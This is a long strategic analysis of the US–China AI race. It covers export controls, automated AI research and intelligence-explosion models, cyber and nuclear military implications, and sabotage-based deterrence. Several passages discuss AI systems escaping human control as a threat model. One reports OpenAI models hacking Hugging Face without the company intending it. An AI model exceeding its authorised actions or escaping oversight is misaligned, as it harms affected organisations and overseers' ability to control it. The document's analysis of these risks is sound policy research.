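Chip controls have so far not prevented talks. Washington issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump there. China has clearly broken off talks only once, in 2024, over Taiwan. But the 2026 talks required little of either side. Xi would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors or a cap on Chinese models while Washington was openly trying to keep China behind.

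Export controls give Washington leverage only if it might lift them, and there is no public record of it offering to relax one in exchange for a limit on AI. Amodei's plan does not include such an offer either. If the United States keeps its controls whatever China does, China's only gain from restraint is a lower risk of disaster. That may be worth a lot, but Beijing would have to believe that American companies would slow down too.

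It is also unclear what Washington could offer. Beijing has already turned down the H200 and would probably be more interested in advanced lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, which would help Chinese companies make their own chips. Those concessions would be the hardest to take back, so the United States would lose much of its leverage as soon as it made them.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks both governments have overused supply chains as weapons. In the DigiChina forum, he argues that escalating to force a settlement has caused damage without producing stable leverage. He suggests that Washington consider including China in the defensive use of models like Mythos, for example to protect critical infrastructure. That would address the fear that Lee describes without giving China any chips. But such models are just as useful for attack, so Washington would have to tightly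 control access.

Controls may also affect how well a future limit could work. As long as TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, its production records provide a reasonable count of them. Those records don't cover chips that China makes itself. If the controls lead China to build a large chip industry of its own, inspectors will need much more Chinese cooperation to count its chips than they would today.

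## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Much of the argument over slowing AI development assumes that a country only months behind might never catch up. Few technologies give the leader such a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and had roughly caught up by the early 1970s. AI might be different because it can do some of the research that produces better AI.

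### The argument for a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. His answer depended on how far ahead the leader was and how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Leaders in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead of that size, the first project would finish the transition before any rival had started if it took days, but several projects would probably reach superintelligence at around the same time if it took decades.

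Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the lead is measured in months. Chinese spies steal a leading American model, but China still trails because it has less compute.

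The argument has five premises:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research, so better AI makes progress faster.
2. This effect feeds on itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating.
3. The leading country speeds up first because it has the best AI.
4. Its rival cannot copy or steal the leader's advances fast enough to close the gap.
5. Before the rival catches up, the leader becomes powerful enough to stop it from ever doing so.

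In 2026 the argument entered the policy debate. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many supporters of chip controls as believing that the United States has a limited window to use its lead in compute, before models can build their successors without human help. It contrasts them with Jensen Huang, who treated self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the warning now also comes from inside AI companies.

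### How much AI already speeds up AI research

At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. With people giving only general oversight, it did 1% of research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. But a company can produce much more code without making much faster progress.

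METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how fast AI is progressing. Its team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

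METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure, which matters most for the argument.

If the doubling is real, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have become about ten times as productive. She reasons that a model's ability depends on both training compute and methods, and compute did not start growing faster, so methods had to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, achieving that speed-up through labour alone takes the square of that number, or four to nine times as much labour. Her estimate is higher still because ideas become harder to find as researchers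 use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The disagreement matters for the rivalry with China because the more the speed-up depends on compute, the harder it will be for a country with fewer chips to reproduce it.

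The first premise therefore looks sound for coding and experiments with clear results. Epoch AI finds the acceleration in AI abilities concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The claim that the leading country speeds up first has less support, since no comparable study of a Chinese laboratory has appeared.

### Time horizons and an eight-month lag

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

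Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in the spring. The ratio between the leader's time horizon and the follower's is then

2^(8 / 3.6) ≈ 4.7

If the leader can handle a 27-hour task (most of a working week), the follower can handle one of just under six hours (most of a working day).

This ratio alone does not show that China is falling further behind. If both countries keep doubling every 3.6 months, eight months later the leader reaches 126 hours and the follower 27. The difference grows from 21 hours to 99, but the ratio stays at 4.7 and the lag at eight months.

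A lag that stays the same in months can still become a larger gap when progress speeds up. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, so an eight-month lag put the follower behind by a factor of only 2.2. If automated research doubled today's pace but caused no further speedup, the same lag would put the follower behind by a factor of about 22.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With that uncertainty, the factor of 4.7 becomes a range of 4.1 to 5.5. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

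Earlier estimates for single models were even less certain. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over twelve times the bottom, a much larger difference than eight months of progress would produce.

The practical meaning of a ratio of task lengths is also unclear. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. A model that can handle tasks 4.7 times as long might be slightly more useful to an army or a research team, or it might be able to do something the weaker model cannot do at all.

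### When the lead widens, holds or shrinks

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's ability, k sets the overall speed, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

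Now give two countries this equation and start the follower eight months behind. If it copies nothing, it repeats the leader's path exactly, so it stays eight months behind whatever r is. The ratio between the two countries' abilities changes, however. If the leader's ability currently doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio develops like this:

| Feedback (r) | Ratio now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
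|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 9.6 | About 3,300 |

The starting ratios differ because the leader made different amounts of progress in the previous eight months. When r is 1.2, an ordinary lead becomes enormous even though the follower is no further behind in time, because self-improvement lets the leader make more progress each month.

The last row exaggerates the speed. In the equation, all progress comes from AI's own contribution, whereas much of today's progress comes from adding chips. The leader's ability also becomes infinite after about 26 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and points out that ability may level off at some upper limit. The follower would then reach the same limit eight months after the leader, and the ratio would fall back to 1. If there is such a limit, a lead that comes only from being first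 is temporary unless the leader uses the time to stop its rival.

Ord also shows that growth towards infinity requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If training each new generation of models always took three months, an eight-month lag would equal about 2.7 generations. A follower would then trail by a finite factor, about 6 if ability doubled with each generation and about 460 if it rose tenfold.

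Copying changes the result. Measure the gap in doublings, so that eight months at today's pace is 2.2 of them, and suppose that copying alone would halve the gap every h months. If the countries have equal resources and the gap is fairly small, it widens when

h > D / (r − 1)

where D is the leader's current doubling time in months. With D at 3.6 and r at 1.2, the follower has to halve the gap every 18 months to keep it from growing. If the leader's doubling time fell to 0.9 months, the follower would have to do so every four and a half months. If r is 1 or less, any copying makes the gap shrink.

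China does not have equal resources, though. Suppose its own research is half as fast as America's and r is 1. Without copying, China falls another month behind every two months. If copying alone would halve the gap every year, the lag settles at 8.7 months. That is near the top of the range of recent estimates, so China could be relying heavily on copying even if its lag is steady.

### Diminishing returns and the need for compute

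Whether the lead grows explosively depends on the strength of the feedback, which researchers can estimate only roughly. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for what economists call the returns to research effort. This differs from r in Ord's equation, but it also has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If it stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half.

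They stress that these estimates rest on limited historical data and simplified models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics such as the computer scientist François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent a rapid takeoff. Chan and colleagues think today's productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

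A laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on real chips. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the dispute is over whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can, AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips; otherwise, the extra researchers would mostly wait for results. Experiments may also have to grow along with the largest models. In that case, the limited evidence that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

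METR's findings at Anthropic weaken the most extreme version of this objection. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour could not have doubled the pace of progress if a shortage of experiments strictly limited it. He still thinks such a shortage could appear later and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Tasks that AI cannot do may also hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from its efficiency, meaning how much it achieves on those tasks per unit of compute. Efficiency brought lower returns in 80% of the paper's simulated cases, which made it the more likely bottleneck. A laboratory can partly make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it, but only if it has enough chips.

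The need for compute makes an explosion less likely, but it may help the leader keep its lead. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If China had as many researchers as the United States but a sixth of the compute, it would progress about 45% as fast. If AI did all the research, China would progress only a sixth as fast, because automated researchers also run on chips and a sixth of the compute would mean a sixth of the labour. Automating research would therefore make chip shortages slow progress more than they do today. The calculation treats each country as one laboratory and leaves out copying, so it probably makes China's position look worse than it is.

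### Copying and theft

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through distillation, which requires access to the leader's model. The leader can deny them that access by keeping its best models private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when one counts its internal models. A company that withheld a model would lose sales, but it might accept that if the model was more valuable for research than as a product. Chinese developers could therefore find it harder to copy the leader just as its progress speeds up.

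The other way to copy a model is to steal it. A model's parameters fit on ordinary storage devices, and Soviet spies stole key information from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Stricter security also has drawbacks. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that isolated facilities and close surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

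A stolen model does not come with the chips to run millions of copies. In the two-country model with r at 1, China would be eight months behind again 16 months after a theft that closed the gap completely, if it copied nothing more and its own research was half as fast as America's. If its research was a sixth as fast, this would take less than ten months. Repeated thefts could keep China close, so the premise that rivals cannot copy fast enough depends as much on the security of American laboratories as on the nature of AI.

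### The view that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a superintelligent system might design a new drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

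If they are right, a lead in models turns into power slowly. A ministry that needs three years to reorganise around a new model gains little from getting it eight months before its rival, because the rival will have an equally good model long before the ministry finishes reorganising. The follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes.

Kapoor and his co-authors also doubt that AI can yet automate research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

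People who think a lead in AI could be decisive can reply that AI companies change unusually quickly and that much of their work has measurable results. Chan and colleagues describe staff who already delegate all their coding to teams of AI systems. Research can also speed up a great deal while humans still choose its direction, as Anthropic's seems to have done. These are good reasons to think AI research can move quickly, but they do much less to show that governments or armies could use the results within a few months, except perhaps in cyberattacks, which need no new factories or equipment.

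### Sudden power as a security problem

The research organisation RAND treats a sudden lead as a risk to plan for, without assuming it will happen. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd begin with "wonder weapons", which could give whoever had them first a decisive advantage. One example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate. The other four problems are broader shifts in national power, amateurs who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that escape human control, and instability caused by the race itself. Mitre and Predd warn that a policy to address one problem can worsen another. Speeding up to get a wonder weapon first, for instance, leaves less time to make sure people can control it.

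A 2025 RAND collection cited by Rendall and colleagues includes differing views of the danger. Fearon points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

Governments may also be unable to tell who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they would win a confrontation. If one had also secretly broken into the other's networks, the victim would overestimate its own strength. A lead can be dangerous before it is decisive, because a rival may act on the belief that it soon will be.

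### Why racing may defeat its own aims

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state expecting superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should not race for it. The advantage would have to come from a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match gradual gains, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. They see three barriers between such a state and victory.

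The first is war, because a rival that believed it was about to lose its independence might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. China might hold back if it did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race it. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but a project that used so many chips and so much power would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it might win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because China can keep up if it steals the work and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

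The second barrier is the risk of losing control of the system. A jump in AI capability large enough to overwhelm every other country's armed forces would leave researchers very little time to develop new safeguards.

A state that got past the first two dangers would face a third at home. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or a small group of officials, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect its democracy could lose that democracy as a result of winning.

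The paper convincingly answers people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It is less convincing about what a state should do if its rival races anyway, since racing is then the better choice under the paper's own payoffs. The paper also argues that a country pulling ahead gradually would give its rivals time to respond, but the two-country model suggests that rivals could find this warning hard to interpret. With r at 1.2, the gap in ability less than triples in the first year and grows more than three-hundredfold in the second, while the lag stays at eight months throughout. A rival that watched only the lag might not react until it was nearly too late, and a rival that feared reacting too late might strike much too early.

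Their case is also weaker against a government that wants a lead of a few months only to make time for safety work, as Amodei proposes. Such a government does not need permanent dominance, but its data centres would look much the same to Beijing as those of one that does.

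## Whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance

A country with the best AI models gains military power only if its armed forces can use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents with cyberweapons, drones and similar tools, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard its opponents' nuclear weapons as well.

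### Cyber operations

A better model adds to military power most directly through hacking, because the model does the work itself. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). In July, OpenAI's models had hacked a real company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI intending it. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

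Nobody has publicly shown that a model can switch off a rival's power grid or military communications on command. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Military networks are also harder to enter than a company's website, and an attacker has to stay hidden inside them until it is time to strike.

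Still, a lead of a few months probably matters more in hacking than in any other military use of AI. The leader can find and fix the flaws in its own systems before a rival's models can find them. The rival's systems stay exposed in the meantime, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water companies sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

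On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged an immediate move to newer cryptography. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) links that warning to the findings. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards. They are withholding their methods.

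For an undisclosed period, the US government knew, thanks to two private companies, of weaknesses in systems that other countries still trusted. There is no public evidence that it used the weaknesses for spying, or that they are practical enough for that. But an early warning alone is useful, because American agencies could start replacing their own systems first.

The advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third laboratory with an equally good model could probably find them too. If Chinese laboratories are three to nine months behind, one of them might find such weaknesses in 2027, perhaps before Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems to the new standards, as they plan to do by the middle of that year. The lag may be longer, since most estimates of it compare only released models.

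China can also adopt new cryptography, so the announcement gave away part of the American advantage. But Chinese officials also learned that the US government may hear of such discoveries first, and they cannot know what else American laboratories have found.

### Targeting, drones and weapons research

Armed forces already use AI to sort satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video. With the Maven system, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, the magazine +972 reported that year. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The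 Israeli army disputed the account.

These systems are older than today's frontier models. They show that AI can choose targets much faster than people can, but they provide little evidence about the value of having the best model. An army that finds targets ten times faster also needs enough missiles to hit them, and officers who can tell when the system is wrong.

In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that automatic guidance raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because a drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts off its pilot. The software only has to recognise a truck or a tank, which a small model on a cheap chip can do. Once both sides have such software, the number of drones matters more, and Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. In a 2026 RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues list quantity versus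 quality as one of four competitions that AI could change. Large swarms that search a wide area and divide up targets without human help are still mostly a projection.

AI's clearest results in weapons research involve work that a computer can check. Mythos Preview helped find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Physical weapons are harder because, although designing one can now take hours, somebody still has to build it, test it and produce it in quantity. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reversed the goal of their drug-design software, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, but the researchers did not make any of them.

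### Whether AI could break nuclear deterrence

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. This ability to retaliate, called a second-strike capability, also limits what a stronger rival can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to give up something it considers vital.

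In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, concluded that AI probably would not remove this limit, though they were less sure about a very sudden jump in ability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they considered three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying every enemy weapon, disabling the systems that carry launch orders, and shooting down the missiles that survive.

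Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for a submarine's wake. But an attacker would have to watch an enormous area continuously, and the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, when those submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force at once.

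AI is more promising for finding mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China move around on large trucks. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and a model could be trained to recognize launchers using pictures from China's military parades in Beijing. Both countries have cheap countermeasures, such as using decoys, hanging netting over roads and moving the launchers at night.

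An attacker also has to find nearly everything. If it has a probability p of destroying each launcher and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all n of them is pⁿ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, I is the cost of the attack itself, and V is how much the attacker must gain from success to break even. With 100 launchers, D at 100 and I at 1, the results are:

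| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 (π) | Gain needed to break even (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | About 17,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 12 |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, a strike would be worthwhile only if the gain were worth more than the damage from a nuclear attack. Raising that chance by less than one percentage point would make the strike look far more attractive, so a rival would have reason to worry about small advances. It is also doubtful that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', as the calculation assumes, because a new sensor could expose many launchers together and a good decoy could protect many.

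Nuclear command systems may be more vulnerable to AI than the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 parts, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to affect such systems. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even disabling the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

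Missile defence would have to stop hundreds of warheads, mixed with decoys, in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one. Better software could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but the attacker can disguise both. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

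Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that AI could make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps armies deceive each other. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon likewise thinks countermeasures could defeat a first strike, even one planned by a superintelligence.

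### The case that deterrence could fail

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe because defeating them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once: radar satellites to find submarine wakes and missile trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A country without comparable AI could not build countermeasures as cheaply.

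In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always outspend the defender. The advantage reverses if the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on production and launch operations. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth of today's level, production would also have to become roughly three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many components are expensive mainly due to their design and testing. For example,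 the parts in a $100,000 device for orienting satellites may cost only a few thousand dollars.

He does identify a weakness in the optimistic view, which assumes that defenders have time to respond. Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than the threatened state adapts. A rival would see thousands of new satellites and could build more missiles, but it might not notice that American software had become much better at analysing images the United States already collected.

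The level of protection a country needs is partly a political question. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a nuclear arsenal would be pointless because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long thought limiting the damage worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI could therefore make American threats more credible, and frighten China, even if it could not guarantee a perfect strike.

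### What the nuclear monopoly allowed

The closest precedent for a decisive technological lead is the American nuclear monopoly from August 1945 to August 1949. It gave the United States much less influence over the Soviet Union than one might expect. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about the atomic bomb in the American secretary of state's pocket and conceded very little. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe, and in 1946 it opposed an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin four months later.

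The American monopoly on nuclear weapons probably helped Washington resist Soviet demands. In August 1945 President Truman refused Stalin's request to occupy part of Hokkaido, and Stalin gave up the idea. During the Berlin blockade the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. The bomb may also have encouraged West European governments to join NATO in 1949. Historians disagree about how much the monopoly influenced any of these events.

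The results were modest partly because the arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military review led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to start another war. Winter-Levy thinks similar restraints might apply to a country that led in AI.

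An AI lead would differ from the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. A developer can copy a finished model as often as its chips allow, and a government can use it for spying or sabotage without breaking a taboo as strong as the one on nuclear weapons. But China could respond with hundreds of nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do during the monopoly. The United States would therefore need a much larger lead in AI, relative to China's defences, before it could dictate terms.

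The US nuclear monopoly ended earlier than American intelligence expected. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A country leading in AI might similarly misjudge how long its lead would last.

### What the trailing side could do

If the United States began to widen its lead in AI, China could try to catch up by making its own chips or stealing American models, but these efforts might not work fast enough. It could also protect itself by building more missiles, submarines and launchers. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. Expanding its arsenal is slow and expensive, but China can do it without attacking anyone or understanding the latest American model.

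An attack on American data centres would be far more dangerous. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centres serving the armed forces will become plausible targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. An enemy could also interfere with their electricity or supplies, or stir up local opposition to them.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leaders have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed one against the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither target yet had nuclear weapons. China would be attacking a stronger country that could retaliate with thousands of them, so these examples make a strike look more likely than it probably is.

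A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, which would hurt American AI without an attack on American territory. The United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for the island. If American compute stopped growing entirely and China's tripled every year, China would close a sixfold gap in about 1.6 years.

The real effect would be smaller. TSMC also has plants in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel can make some advanced chips. China would probably lose imported equipment and memory for its own chip industry, as well as the American chips it rents abroad. It also could not count on capturing TSMC's plants in working order, because they depend on foreign machines, software and chemicals.

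A blockade would also take time to have an effect, because chips already in American data centres would keep running. It would come too late if superintelligence were a few weeks away, and if superintelligence were ten years away, China could wait and build its own chip factories. As a response to AI, a move against Taiwan makes most sense if Chinese leaders expect a decisive American lead in perhaps two to five years. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan long predates concerns about AI, and other considerations, such as whether China could win a war, would probably matter more.

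### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would not attempt any project that might give them a strategic monopoly or escape human control, because they would expect rivals to disable it. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. MAIM instead relies on stopping the project before it succeeds, since rivals might be unable to retaliate afterwards.

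They think this situation largely exists already, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep a crisis under control, they want governments to agree in advance on a series of steps:

| Step | Examples | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | The rival suspects theft of its research |
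| Covert sabotage | Making chips fail or degrading a training run | The developer restarts from a saved copy |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants | The rival responds in kind |
| Physical attack | Missiles fired at data centres | War begins |
| Wider hostilities | Threats to targets unrelated to AI | The war becomes nuclear |

They would also put data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

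Critics object that nobody can say exactly what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the line for sabotage. MIRI replies that automation advances gradually, so a state can approach that line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For instance, Anthropic's rapid automation of its own research during 2026 offered no obvious moment to intervene.

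A rival would also have trouble seeing how far a project had got. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials. They could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Suppose a project is close to a breakthrough in 2% of the months when analysts check it, and they judge correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is close. Only about 16% of their alarms would then be genuine (0.018 / 0.116).

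The threat of sabotage might not deter states either. Researchers at RAND argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. For example, if success is worth 100, failure means a loss of 10 and sabotage works 80% of the time, racing has an expected value of 12 (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10), compared with zero for stopping. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to raise the loss from failure above 25, probably by threatening something other than the project. MIRI considers that far more dangerous than threatening the project alone, because the conflict would be more likely to escalate out of control. In the simulation exercises the MIRI author attended, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

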